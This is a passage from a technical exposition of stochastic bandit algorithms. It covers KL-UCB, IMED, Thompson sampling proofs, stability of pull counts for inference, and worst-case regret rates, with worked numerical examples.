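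Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, removed both factors. They grouped the possible sample sizes into slices of geometrically increasing length and bounded the error probability for each slice as a whole. Allowing for the unknown sample size then multiplies the error probability by roughly (log t)² instead of a power of t, so f(t) = log t + 3 log log t is large enough. They also compared each arm's bound with μ⋆ separately, which avoids counting the margin twice.

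For rewards between 0 and 1, the leading term falls from 8 log T / Δ² pulls to log T / (2Δ²). This rescales to 74 pulls in the running example, so optimism attains the Lai–Robbins constant for Gaussian rewards with known variance. The lower-order terms are still large. At T = 10,000, the explicit bound of Cappé and colleagues for such rewards is about 511 pulls, which is less than half of UCB1's guarantee but almost seven times its own leading term.

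### Building the interval from KL divergence

With rewards of 0 or 1, even a well-tuned Hoeffding margin can be much too wide. Hoeffding's inequality allows for a variance of 0.25, that of a fair coin. A coin that succeeds 1% of the time has a variance of 0.0099, so its average settles much sooner.

KL-UCB replaces the fixed margin with a test of each candidate mean. Its index for an arm is the largest q for which

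N · kl(average, q) ≤ log t

where kl is the KL divergence between two coins, as before. The left-hand side measures the evidence in the arm's rewards against a success probability of q. The index is therefore the highest mean that the learner cannot yet reject at a threshold of log t. An inferior arm's index falls below μ⋆ when N · kl(μ(a), μ⋆) passes log t, which is precisely the number of pulls in the lower bound. There is no simple formula for q, but standard numerical methods find it quickly. With the Gaussian divergence, the same test gives back Lai and Robbins' margin.

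The idea is older than the name. Lai and Robbins' 1985 rule for coins already compared the divergence between an arm's average and the leader's with a threshold of this kind, and Burnetas and Katehakis (1996) used a general version. Garivier and Cappé contributed a short proof that works at finite horizons. With 3 log log t added to the threshold, they showed that for every ε > 0

E[N(a)] ≤ (1 + ε) · log T / kl(μ(a), μ⋆) + C₁ · log log T + C₂ / T^β

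where C₁ is a constant and C₂ and β depend on ε. The log log T term covers the rounds in which the best arm's index is too low. The leading term covers the pulls needed before arm a's index falls below μ⋆. After that, arm a gets extra pulls only if its average is too high by a fixed amount, and the probability of this decreases exponentially with the number of pulls.

The guarantee holds for any rewards between 0 and 1, because no such reward is more spread out, in the sense the proof requires, than a reward that is either 0 or 1 and has the same mean. The guarantee is always better than the Hoeffding version, since kl(p, q) is at least 2(p − q)². It matches the lower bound only when all rewards are either 0 or 1.

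### A click-rate example

Suppose a website shows one of two adverts to each of 1,000,000 visitors. Visitors click on the better advert 2% of the time and the other 1%. The gap is 0.01 clicks per visitor, so showing the worse advert to everyone would lose 10,000 clicks. The table below compares three ways of building the interval. The last column is the upper bound on the worse advert's click rate after 4,000 displays and 40 clicks, calculated with t = 1,000,000.

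| Interval | Leading term for pulls of the worse advert | Clicks lost | Upper bound after 4,000 displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 4,400 | 44 | 0.021 |
| Hoeffding, optimally tuned | 69,000 | 691 | 0.052 |
| UCB1 | 1,105,000 | 11,050 | 0.093 |

After 4,000 displays, the KL-based learner has almost ruled out a rate of 2% or higher for the worse advert, while the tuned Hoeffding interval still includes rates above 5%. UCB1's guarantee exceeds the total number of visitors, so it is uninformative at this horizon.

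All three figures are leading terms of guarantees. The policies themselves should do somewhat better, because the better advert's bound also stays above its true rate, which makes them less likely to display the worse advert. The noise-free balance used earlier gives about 3,900 displays of the worse advert with KL divergence, 43,000 with the tuned Hoeffding interval and 114,000 with UCB1. The extra 3 log log t in the KL-UCB proof would raise the leading figure at this horizon from 4,400 to about 7,000, but Garivier and Cappé recommend leaving it out in practice.

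### What simulations found

Garivier and Cappé compared KL-UCB with five other policies on two coins with success probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. They ran each policy 50,000 times for up to 20,000 rounds. Their version of UCB used the tuned Hoeffding margin, which is half as wide as UCB1's, so the comparison probably understates KL-UCB's advantage over UCB1.

For these coins, the leading terms at 20,000 rounds are 223 pulls of the worse coin for KL-UCB and 495 for the tuned UCB. Most policies made around 300 such pulls on average. KL-UCB made significantly fewer than its leading term, and the gap between it and UCB was smaller than the twofold difference in their constants. Even on this easy problem, 20,000 rounds were too few for the asymptotic formulas to be accurate.

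The difference was larger on a second problem, modelled on internet advertising. The best of ten arms had a success rate of 0.1, and the other nine were split evenly among rates of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The constant multiplying log T in the regret is 17 for KL-UCB and 65 for the tuned Hoeffding margin. Over 50,000 runs, Cappé and colleagues found "a huge gap in performance" between the two, and KL-UCB's average regret was below the asymptotic formula even at the longer horizons.

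Estimating average regret takes many simulation runs because much of it comes from the rare runs in which the best arm gives low rewards early on. Garivier and Cappé found that results from 1,000 runs or fewer were unreliable and tended to make risky policies look better than they were. One such policy was UCB1-Tuned, a variant of UCB1 in which Auer and colleagues set each arm's margin using its estimated variance. They had no regret bound for it, but it did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their tests.

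Those tests covered seven coin problems with 100,000 rounds each, averaged over only 100 runs, so the rankings are somewhat uncertain. The best policy on most of the problems explored at random rather than optimistically, with a probability that fell in proportion to 1/t. Auer and colleagues proved that its regret is also logarithmic if the learner knows a lower limit on the smallest gap, whereas UCB1 and KL-UCB need no knowledge of the gaps. They also had to search for a good exploration rate on each problem, and the policy's performance deteriorated rapidly when the rate was wrong.

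### Other reward distributions

KL-UCB extends to other one-parameter families by changing the divergence. Cappé and colleagues tested this on six arms whose rewards were Poisson counts, such as orders per hour, truncated at 10. Using the Poisson divergence instead of the coin divergence reduced regret about tenfold over 20,000 rounds. In another test, with truncated exponential rewards, the coin divergence gave no significant improvement over Hoeffding's margin because the means were not close to either end of the range.

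When the learner knows only the range of the rewards, it can test candidate distributions against all the rewards observed from an arm. The arm's index is the highest mean among the distributions that the test does not reject. The candidates must include distributions that can give the maximum reward, even if the learner has never seen it. Otherwise, an arm whose first rewards were all 0 would have an index of 0. Cappé and colleagues proved that this version attains the constant in the lower bound when each arm has finitely many possible rewards, and *KL-UCB-switch* (2018) extended the result to all distributions on a bounded range.

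The approach does not work for every model. *A Note on KL-UCB+ Policy for the Stochastic Bandit* (Honda, 2019) notes that the original form of KL-UCB has polynomial regret for Gaussian rewards with unknown means and variances. A likely cause is a small sample with almost no spread. If the best arm's first two rewards are low and nearly equal, its estimated variance is tiny, and its upper bound can stay too low for a long time.

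### IMED

Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence, or IMED, attains the same constant without building an interval. Honda and Takemura (2015), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of a New Bandit Algorithm for Semi-Bounded Rewards*, defined its index as

N · K_inf(observed rewards, highest average) + log N

and the learner plays the arm with the lowest value. The first term is the evidence that the arm's mean is no higher than the leader's average. It is zero for the leader, so the leader's index is just the logarithm of its number of pulls. Another arm gets a turn when its own evidence plus log N falls below that number.

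Since the leader receives nearly all the rounds, the policy stops playing an inferior arm when N · K_inf reaches about log T − log N. The leading term of N is still log T / K_inf, but subtracting log N noticeably lowers the count at ordinary horizons. In the click-rate example, without noise, the two sides balance at about 2,000 displays of the worse advert, roughly half the number for KL-UCB. The negative log log T term in the previous section comes from this policy.

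KL-UCB+ similarly modifies KL-UCB, replacing log t with log(t/N). Honda proved that it attains the constant for coins, using the same method as the proof for IMED. This method estimates how long the learner waits before playing the best arm again, rather than how often the best arm's index is too low. In Garivier and Cappé's ten-arm test, KL-UCB+ had a lower average regret than KL-UCB, but there were hints that it occasionally did very badly.

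IMED also suits problems in which losses have no known limit. If the reward is minus the time that a network takes to deliver a file, the best possible value is known but the worst may not be. KL-UCB with the coin divergence needs both ends of the range, and its constant grows without limit as the assumed worst case becomes more extreme. Honda and Takemura proved that IMED attains the constant in the lower bound given only the upper end, provided that very large losses are exponentially rare. IMED also takes less computation than the version of KL-UCB that uses all the observed values, which has to process the leading arm's whole history in every round. IMED needs to do so only for the other arms, whose histories grow on average like log T.

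## How does Thompson sampling reach the logarithmic limit?

In each round, Thompson sampling draws one plausible mean for every arm from the learner's posterior and plays the arm with the highest draw, without needing a confidence margin. An arm with little data has a wide posterior, so its draws are sometimes high even if its past rewards are low. With a lot of data, an arm's draws stay close to its average reward.

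### The algorithm, round by round

For rewards of 0 or 1, the usual choice is a uniform prior on each arm's success probability. After s successes and f failures, the posterior is the Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution. Its mean is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), and it narrows as the arm collects data. The learner repeats three steps:

1. Draw a number from each arm's posterior.
2. Play the arm with the highest number.
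3. Add 1 to that arm's successes or failures.

The table shows four rounds with two coins, using made-up draws and rewards. The fourth column gives the probability, before the draws, that the learner will play arm 2.

| Round | Posterior of arm 1 | Posterior of arm 2 | Chance of playing arm 2 | Draws | Arm played | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 1/2 | 0.38 and 0.71 | 2 | 0 |
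| 2 | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 2) | 1/3 | 0.64 and 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 2) | 1/6 | 0.45 and 0.52 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(2, 2) | 3/10 | 0.81 and 0.47 | 1 | 1 |

After two rounds, arm 1 has one success and arm 2 one failure. The greedy rule would never play arm 2 again, but Thompson sampling still gives it a one in six chance of being played next. In this example arm 2 is played and succeeds, which raises its chance in the next round to three in ten. Another success for arm 1 then lowers arm 2's chance to one in five.

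For Gaussian rewards with known variance σ², the learner draws from the Gaussian posterior described earlier. Without a prior, the learner plays each arm once and then draws a value for each arm from a Gaussian centred on that arm's average reward, with variance σ²/N, where N is the number of times it has played the arm.

### Why random draws explore enough

The draws for all the arms together form one possible instance, sampled from the posterior. The learner plays the best arm in that instance, so the probability that it plays a given arm equals the posterior probability that the arm is best.

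In the running example, after 1,000 rounds, arm 1 has given 950 rewards averaging 0.5 and arm 2 has given 50 averaging 0. Without a prior, Thompson sampling's draws for the two arms have standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.14. Arm 2's draw is higher with probability 0.00028, or about once in 3,500 rounds. With Lai and Robbins' margin and the same data, the learner would return to arm 2 at about round 3,350. Both policies wait a similar time before returning to arm 2, but Thompson sampling returns at a random moment.

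The logarithm comes from how fast this probability falls. For coins, the chance that a draw from Beta(s + 1, f + 1) exceeds a value y equals the probability that s + f + 1 flips of a coin with success probability y give at most s successes. It measures how easily an arm with mean y could have produced such a poor record. For an inferior arm a with N pulls and y close to μ⋆, this probability falls roughly as exp(−N · KL), where KL is the divergence in the Lai–Robbins bound. After log T / KL pulls, the probability is about 1/T per round, so the learner can expect only about one more pull of the arm over T rounds.

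We can roughly compare Thompson sampling with the optimistic policies by again fixing the averages at their true values and also giving the Thompson sampler the best arm's mean. The table gives the resulting number of wrong pulls in the running example and in the click-rate example from the previous section.

| Policy | Running example, T = 10,000 | Click-rate example, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
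| UCB1 | 214 | 114,000 |
| Interval from KL divergence | 62 | 3,900 |
| IMED | 43 | 2,000 |
| Thompson sampling | 41 | 2,000 |

Thompson sampling performs almost the same as IMED. After 41 pulls in the running example, the probability that arm 2's draw exceeds 0.5 is nearly nine times smaller than exp(−N · KL). This smaller probability reduces the number of times arm 2 is pulled at ordinary horizons but does not change the constant in front of log T.

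The calculation again leaves out noise. Under Thompson sampling, the main danger from noise is that the best arm's early rewards are low by chance. The learner then plays an inferior arm until it happens to sample a high value from the best arm's posterior.

### From a 1933 proposal to a proof

Thompson proposed the rule in 1933. Researchers in reinforcement learning rediscovered it several times, but it attracted little attention in the bandit literature. In 2011, Chapelle and Li called it "surprisingly unpopular" in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*. They found it highly competitive on simulated and real data and argued that it should be a standard baseline.

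*Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) summarises those experiments. In simulations, Thompson sampling's regret was comparable to the Lai–Robbins bound. In display advertising and news recommendation, it matched or beat popular methods such as UCB. It also coped better when rewards arrived late or in batches, probably because an optimistic policy makes nearly the same choice in every round until new data arrive, whereas random draws spread the choices over several arms. Microsoft was already using the idea of Thompson sampling to predict clicks on search adverts in Bing.

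Before this work, the available proofs showed only that the regret grows more slowly than T. Agrawal and Goyal proved the first logarithmic bound. For two arms with gap Δ, the regret is at most of order

log T / Δ + 1/Δ³

The constants in this bound are large. With two arms, the proof treats the inferior arm as sufficiently sampled only after 24 log T / Δ² pulls. For a gap of 0.25 and T = 10,000, this is 3,537 pulls, three times the leading term of UCB1's guarantee. With more arms, the bound is of order (Σ 1/Δ(a)²)² · log T, where the sum is over the inferior arms. For nine inferior arms, each with a gap of 0.25, the squared sum is 20,736, whereas the corresponding sum of 1/Δ(a) in UCB1's guarantee is 36.

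Kaufmann, Korda and Munos proved in 2012 that Thompson sampling attains the exact Lai–Robbins constant for coins. Later that year, Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, gave another proof of the same result. For K coins and every ε between 0 and 1, they showed that

R(T) ≤ (1 + ε) · Σ Δ(a) · log T / kl(μ(a), μ⋆) + O(K/ε²)

The last term does not grow with T, but it depends on the arms' means. The same method gives a worst-case bound of order √(KT log T).

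These bounds are on fixed-instance regret. The learner uses a uniform prior as part of the algorithm, but the theorem does not assume that the success probabilities were drawn from it. The guarantee is therefore directly comparable with those for UCB1 and KL-UCB.

The result also covers other rewards between 0 and 1 if the learner converts each reward to a random success or failure. It records a reward of 0.7, for example, as a success with probability 0.7 and otherwise as a failure. The recorded outcomes then behave exactly like flips of a coin whose success probability is the arm's mean. This conversion loses information when the real rewards vary less than coin flips, as the film ratings did.

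### Why an unlucky start does not starve the best arm

The proof for UCB1 relies on the best arm's index almost always exceeding μ⋆, even when the learner has rarely or never played that arm. Thompson sampling lacks this guarantee, because the best arm's draw is below its true mean about half the time. Suppose the learner has never played the best coin and knows from long experience that another coin has mean 0.4. The best coin's draw is uniform between 0 and 1, so the learner plays the worse coin with probability about 0.4, however many times it has already played it.

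Agrawal and Goyal deal with this in their second proof by choosing, for each inferior arm a, two thresholds x and y with μ(a) < x < y < μ⋆. Every pull of a then falls into one of three cases.

**Arm a's average is above x.** The probability that the average of N coin flips is that far above the true mean shrinks exponentially with N. The expected number of such pulls is therefore at most 1 + 1/kl(x, μ(a)), which does not depend on T.

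When arm a's average is at most x, its posterior is centred too low for a draw above y to be common. After N pulls of the arm, such a draw has probability at most exp(−N · kl(x, y)), which falls to 1/T once N reaches log T / kl(x, y). Later pulls of this type add at most 1 in total, so nearly all of the contribution comes from the logarithmic term.

**Arm a's average and draw are both low.** The learner still plays arm a, so the best arm's draw must also be at most y. These are the pulls that an unlucky start can cause.

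To count them, let p be the probability, given the data so far, that the best arm's draw exceeds y. Consider a round in which arm a has the highest draw among the inferior arms and that draw is at most y. The learner plays the best arm whenever its draw exceeds y, which has probability p. It can play arm a only if the best arm's draw is at most y, which has probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so

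P(arm a is played) ≤ ((1 − p)/p) · P(the best arm is played)

where both probabilities refer to rounds in which arm a's average is at most x and its draw at most y. This inequality turns a count of wrong pulls into a count of right ones.

The probability p depends only on the best arm's data, so it stays the same until the learner plays that arm again. The expected number of wrong pulls of this kind between two consecutive pulls of the best arm is therefore at most 1/p − 1, the average number of failures before the first success in independent trials with success probability p. The last step is to average 1/p − 1 over the best arm's possible records and add up the results.

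That average could be large, because p can be tiny after a bad start. The table shows what happens when the best coin has mean 0.5, y is 0.4 and all of the coin's flips so far have failed.

| Failures in a row | Probability of this start | Expected wait, 1/p − 1 | Probability times wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 20 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 275 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 45,600 | 0.04 |

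Each further failure multiplies the wait by about 1/0.6 but halves the probability of the record. Their product is therefore multiplied by about 0.5/0.6 each time, so its sum over all run lengths is finite. The wait grows more slowly than the probability falls because y is below the coin's true mean. If the learner drew from a distribution narrower than the posterior, the wait could grow faster than the probability falls.

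Records with some successes require a harder calculation. Agrawal and Goyal showed that, with δ = μ⋆ − y, the average of 1/p is at most 1 + 3/δ during the first 8/δ pulls of the best arm and then approaches 1 exponentially fast. Summed over all the waits, the excess over 1 is a constant that does not depend on T. The constant is large when y is close to μ⋆. With δ = 0.1, as in the table, the bound allows up to 30 wrong pulls after each of the best arm's first 80 pulls, or 2,400 in total.

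The three contributions add up to log T / kl(x, y) plus constants. Moving x towards μ(a) and y towards μ⋆ brings the leading term arbitrarily close to log T / kl(μ(a), μ⋆), the number of pulls in the lower bound. Moving the thresholds closer to these means also makes the constants larger, which accounts for the K/ε² in the theorem.

Agrawal and Goyal's first proof also bounded the waits between pulls of the best arm, but this was difficult with more than two arms. Even when the best arm's draw was higher than those of all the well-tested arms, a less tested arm's draw could be higher still and prolong the wait. They assumed the worst possible timing for these interruptions, which produced the squared sum in their bound. The comparison between P(arm a is played) and P(the best arm is played) avoids the problem because it holds for any draws from the other arms.

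In the running example, Thompson sampling can recover quickly from a bad start that often traps the greedy rule. Suppose arm 1, the better arm, gives a first reward of −1, and the learner already knows that arm 2 has mean 0. Arm 1's draw exceeds 0 with probability 0.16, so Thompson sampling tries the arm again after about six rounds on average. If arm 1 averaged −1 over ten pulls, the average wait would be nearly 1,300 rounds, but an average reward that low or lower has only about a one-in-a-million chance of occurring.

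### At most twice the mistakes of any policy

The Lai–Robbins constant describes one instance in the limit of a long horizon. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, July 2026) proves a bound that holds at every horizon but is averaged over instances. Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes on average as any other policy, where a mistake is a round in which the learner plays any arm other than the best one. The theorem requires that the learner's prior be calibrated, that the arms be independent under that prior, and that an arm change only when the learner plays it.

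The factor of two can be derived directly when there is only one round to play. Let q(a) be the probability that arm a is the best, and let q be the largest of these values. The policy with the fewest expected mistakes plays the arm most likely to be the best, and is wrong with probability 1 − q. Thompson sampling plays arm a with probability q(a), so it is wrong with probability 1 − Σ q(a)². This is at most 1 − q² = (1 − q)(1 + q), which is less than 2(1 − q) unless q = 1. For example, if one of two arms is the best with probability 0.9, the first policy is wrong with probability 0.10 and Thompson sampling with probability 0.18.

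Over several rounds, another policy might gain further by choosing more informative arms. Sellke and Valiant rule out too large a gain with an inequality for one round at a time. Suppose n + 1 rounds remain. The fewest mistakes that any policy can expect to make are at least the sum of two quantities:

- half the probability that Thompson sampling makes a mistake in the current round;
- the fewest expected mistakes over n further rounds, if the learner first receives a free observation from an arm chosen by Thompson sampling.

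Applying the inequality repeatedly until no rounds remain gives the factor of two for the whole horizon. The proof takes two independent copies of the instance from the posterior and swaps the data of every arm that the competing policy has not played. The policy's choices don't depend on the swapped data, so the swap changes neither its behavior nor the probabilities. An early version of the language model GPT-5.6 found the proof.

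Guha and Munagala had conjectured the result in 2014 and proved it for two arms, where no factor smaller than two is possible. The new theorem also applies to an infinite list of arms, if a best arm exists. An arm's rewards may depend on one another, and "best" can mean something other than the highest mean, such as the lowest variance. The guarantee still holds if later mistakes count for less than earlier ones, or if the horizon is random and unknown to the learner in advance.

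The theorem compares Thompson sampling with a policy that also has to learn, while regret uses a benchmark that already knows the best arm. This makes the theorem useful at short horizons, where even the best possible policy makes many mistakes. It does not apply when pulling one arm gives information about another. It also counts every mistake equally, whether the gap is 0.5 or 0.001, so a factor-of-two bound on mistakes does not imply the same bound on Bayes regret.

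### How steady are the pull counts?

Expected regret depends only on average pull counts. The counts in individual runs can vary widely, especially if two or more arms are equally good. Choosing one of these arms over another does not change the regret, so low regret does not require any particular division of rounds between them. The division does matter to anyone who later uses the data to estimate the arms' means or compare two treatments.

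Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, show how the unsteadiness arises with two equally good Gaussian arms. Let t be the number of rounds so far and let N1 and N2 be the arms' pull counts. With a noise variance of 1 and no prior, the probability that the learner plays arm 1 next is

Φ(√(N2/t) · W1 − √(N1/t) · W2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and W1 and W2 are the errors in the two averages, measured in standard errors. As the data accumulate, the averages approach the true mean, but W1 and W2 keep fluctuating by about 1.

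Suppose each arm has had half the rounds, arm 1's average is one standard error too high and arm 2's is one standard error too low. The learner then plays arm 1 with probability 0.92, whether it has played 1,000 rounds or 1,000,000. Random errors in the averages therefore keep affecting how often the learner plays each arm, and each arm's share of the rounds need not settle at the same value in every run. An ordinary confidence interval can then miss the true value too often, because the sample size depends on the same errors the interval is supposed to measure.

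A policy is stable if each arm's pull count, divided by some fixed function of the horizon, tends to 1 as the horizon grows. Stability makes ordinary confidence intervals valid for long horizons. Earlier work showed that several UCB policies are stable, and Yan and Zhong proved that Thompson sampling becomes stable with either of two optimistic changes.

One change multiplies the variance of every draw by a factor c, so in the example of two equally good arms, the difference between the averages has less influence on the choice. The simulations use c = (1 + log log T)², which is 10.4 at T = 10,000 and lowers the probability of playing arm 1 from 0.92 to 0.67. Halder and colleagues had already introduced this change and proved stability when at most two arms are equally good. The new theorem covers any number of best arms and requires only that c grow without limit, but not almost as fast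 as T.

The other change keeps the variance unchanged and adds a bonus of √(2b · log T / N) to each draw. With b = 1, this is the usual UCB margin for a noise variance of 1, so the policy amounts to UCB with random noise in the index. The bonus is larger for arms with fewer pulls, which pushes the learner back towards an equal split. In the proof, b also has to grow without limit, because the random draws add variation that ordinary UCB does not have.

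With either change, the best arms receive nearly equal shares of the rounds when T is large. The number of pulls of an inferior arm also settles near a known value:

- 2c · log(T/c) / Δ² with the wider draws;
- 2b · log T / Δ² with the bonus.

The Lai–Robbins figure for these rewards is 2 log T / Δ², so the extra exploration multiplies it by roughly c or b. Both factors must grow with T, though they can grow as slowly as log log log T. The regret of the modified policies therefore eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log T, so they are no longer asymptotically optimal.

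Wider draws can also increase regret considerably at ordinary horizons. In the running example, which has only one best arm, the noise-free calculation gives about 250 pulls of arm 2 with c = 10.4, compared with 41 for ordinary Thompson sampling. The real increase is probably smaller, because wider draws also shorten the waits after an unlucky start.

Yan and Zhong tested the three versions on six Gaussian arms with standard deviation 1 and means 1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, using 5,000 runs. Ordinary Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, but its 95% confidence interval for the first arm's mean contained the true value clearly less than 95% of the time at every horizon they tried. With c and b both set to (1 + log log T)², the modified versions' intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, and regret rose by less than the theoretical bounds suggest. Larger values of c and b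 increased regret further but made the intervals only slightly more reliable.

They also tested whether data from each policy could show that one arm was better. When the two arms were equally good, the test falsely found a difference more often than the intended 5% of the time with ordinary Thompson sampling, but close to 5% of the time with the optimistic versions. It also detected real differences more often with the optimistic versions, because they had collected more data on the inferior arm.

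## Why do some results say log T, others log² T or √T?

The rates differ because the results choose the bandit instance differently as the horizon T grows. Regret grows as log T if the instance stays the same, as √T if each horizon gets its own hardest instance, and as log² T if regret is averaged over a fixed, smooth prior. The same policy can have all three rates. From T = 10,000 to T = 1,000,000, log T grows by a factor of 1.5, log² T by a factor of 2.25 and √T by a factor of 10.

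The Lai–Robbins formula overstates the regret when the gap is tiny, because a learner can never lose more than Δ · T (see the earlier table of narrow gaps). The hardest gap for a given horizon is therefore intermediate in size, and it shrinks as T grows.

### Two instances that T rounds cannot tell apart

Suppose the learner knows that one of two Gaussian arms has mean Δ/2 and the other −Δ/2, but not which is which. If we reverse the sign of arm 2's rewards, a pull of either arm has mean Δ/2 when arm 1 is better and −Δ/2 when arm 2 is better, so every pull is equally informative. After t rounds, the learner's best strategy is to choose arm 1 if the sum of these t values is positive and arm 2 if it is negative. This choice is wrong with probability Φ(−Δ√t/2), where Φ is the normal distribution function, as before.

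Now set Δ = 2/√T. Even after all T rounds, the probability of a wrong guess is Φ(−1), or 0.16, and it is higher in every earlier round. Averaged over the two instances, the regret of any policy is then at least

0.16 · Δ · T = 0.32 · √T

so on at least one of them the policy loses that much. At T = 10,000 the gap is 0.02 and the loss is at least 32. Adding up the exact error probabilities round by round, and choosing the gap that makes the total largest, raises the bound to 0.53 · √T. This is 53 at T = 10,000, with a gap of 0.025. A learner that doesn't know the gap has less information, so it cannot do better on both instances.

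More arms make the problem harder because each arm gets a smaller share of the rounds. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) starts from K coins with success probability 0.5. At least one coin gets no more than T/K flips. Suppose that coin's success probability rises by a small multiple of √(K/T). The evidence for the change grows with the number of flips times the square of the difference, which is a small constant here whatever T and K are, so T/K flips are too few to detect it reliably. The learner then misses the better coin in a fixed share of the rounds and loses an amount of order T · √(K/T) = √(KT). The full proof averages over which coin is better and shows that every policy has a worst-case regret of at least √(KT)/20, which is about 16 for ten coins and T = 10,000.

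The √T bound is consistent with the logarithmic rate because it refers to a different instance at each horizon. For two Gaussian arms, the hardest gap falls from 0.025 at T = 10,000 to 0.0025 at T = 1,000,000. On any fixed instance, T eventually becomes large enough to expose the gap, and a good policy's regret then grows as log T. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) connects the two rates by setting the gap to √(K/T) in a gap-dependent lower bound, which gives a bound of order √(KT).

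### UCB1, MOSS and the extra logarithm

UCB1's logarithmic guarantee also limits its worst-case regret. Pick any threshold δ. Rounds spent on arms with gaps below δ lose at most δT in total. Each arm with a larger gap loses at most about 8 log T / δ, by the theorem of Auer and colleagues. With K arms the total is at most about

δT + 8K log T / δ

and the two terms are equal when δ = √(8K log T / T). The worst-case regret is then at most about 5.7 · √(KT log T), which exceeds the order of the lower bound by a factor of √(log T).

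The extra factor arises because UCB1 uses a stricter confidence level than necessary when gaps are small. Playing the worse arm until the end loses about Δ · T, while testing it loses on the order of 1/Δ. An error probability of about 1/(TΔ²) is therefore small enough to keep the expected loss from mistakes comparable to the loss from testing. With T = 10,000, this probability is 1 in 2,500 for a gap of 0.5 and 1 in 4 for a gap of 0.02.

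Audibert and Bubeck's 2009 policy MOSS, short for Minimax Optimal Strategy in the Stochastic case, removes the extra factor. For an arm with N pulls, its index is

average + √(max(log(T/(KN)), 0) / N)

The logarithm shrinks as the arm is pulled more and reaches zero once the arm has been pulled T/K times, its equal share of the rounds. With two arms, rewards between 0 and 1, and T = 10,000, the margins at the end of play compare as follows.

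| Pulls of the arm | UCB1's margin | MOSS's margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 0 |

*On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) gives worst-case regret of order √(KT log T) for UCB1 and √(KT) for MOSS. *Minimax Policy for Heavy-tailed Bandits* (2020) quotes a bound of 49 · √(KT) for MOSS with rewards between 0 and 1. *Selective Reviews of Bandit Problems in AI via a Statistical View* quotes 39 · √(KT) plus the sum of the gaps when the noise is no more spread out than a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. These constants are too large to be useful at ordinary horizons. With two arms and T = 10,000, 39 · √(KT) is about 5,500, which is more than a learner would lose in the running example by always playing the worse arm.

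Lai's 1987 index already used roughly log(T/N) where MOSS has log(T/(KN)). Apart from smaller terms, Ren and Zhang's bound for a Gaussian version of Lai's index has log(TΔ²/σ²) instead of log T. For a fixed gap Δ, the two logarithms grow at the same rate. When Δ is near σ/√T, log(TΔ²/σ²) no longer grows with T, and the bound for that arm is of order σ√T. The same formula therefore gives both the logarithmic rate and, for two arms, the worst-case √T rate.

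MOSS also has a logarithmic guarantee, of order (K/Δ) · log(TΔ²/K), where Δ is the smallest gap. But the factor K/Δ treats every arm as if it had the smallest gap, so one small gap can make the bound much larger. Suppose one of nine inferior arms has a gap of 0.01 and the other eight have gaps of 0.5. Then K is 10 and K/Δ is 1,000, while the sum of 1/Δ(a) in UCB1's guarantee is 116.

Later policies avoid this compromise. Ren and Zhang list several that attain both the exact Lai–Robbins constant on every instance and a worst-case regret of order √(KT). Ménard and Garivier's kl-UCB++ does this for one-parameter exponential families, and KL-UCB-switch achieves the corresponding result for rewards between 0 and 1.

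### Thompson sampling under any calibrated prior

Bayes regret cannot exceed worst-case regret, so MOSS has Bayes regret at most of order √(KT) under every prior on bounded rewards. Thompson sampling does not use upper confidence bounds, but *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) analyses it as though it did.

The argument uses the fact that Thompson sampling plays each arm with the posterior probability that it is best. If the prior is calibrated, the best arm, A⋆, and the arm the learner plays, A, therefore have the same distribution given the history, although they may be different arms.

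Let U(a) be any number computed for arm a from the history alone, such as an upper confidence bound. Because A⋆ and A have the same distribution, U(A⋆) and U(A) have the same average. In the earlier example with two coins, after one success for arm 1 and one failure for arm 2, arm 2 had a 1/6 chance of being the better coin and the same chance of being played next. If U is the 95% point of each arm's posterior, then U(1) = 0.97 and U(2) = 0.78, so U(A⋆) and U(A) both average 5/6 × 0.97 + 1/6 × 0.78 ≈ 0.94.

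Subtracting one average and adding the other leaves the expected loss in a round unchanged:

E[μ(A⋆) − μ(A)] = E[μ(A⋆) − U(A⋆)] + E[U(A) − μ(A)]

The best arm's mean rarely exceeds its own upper bound, so E[μ(A⋆) − U(A⋆)] is negative or very small. The remaining term is the average distance between the played arm's upper bound and its mean. The inequality holds for UCB because the learner chooses the arm with the highest bound, and for Thompson sampling because the bounds of the best arm and the played arm are equal on average.

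The last step of the proof is to add up the distances over all rounds. If an arm's interval has width c/√N after N pulls, the widths over those pulls sum to at most about 2c√N. The sum of √N over K arms is largest when each arm has T/K pulls, when it equals √(KT). Ordinary confidence intervals have c of order √(log T), which gives a Bayes regret bound of order √(KT log T). The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) presents this calculation and notes that it does not require the prior to have any particular structure.

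The learner never computes U, so whoever writes the proof can choose it freely. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, chose the MOSS index. The best arm's mean then exceeds its index by at most 6 · √(K/T) per round on average, or 6 · √(KT) in total, and the played arms' indices exceed their means by at most 7.6 · √(KT) in total. For rewards between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling therefore satisfies

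Bayes regret ≤ 14 · √(KT)

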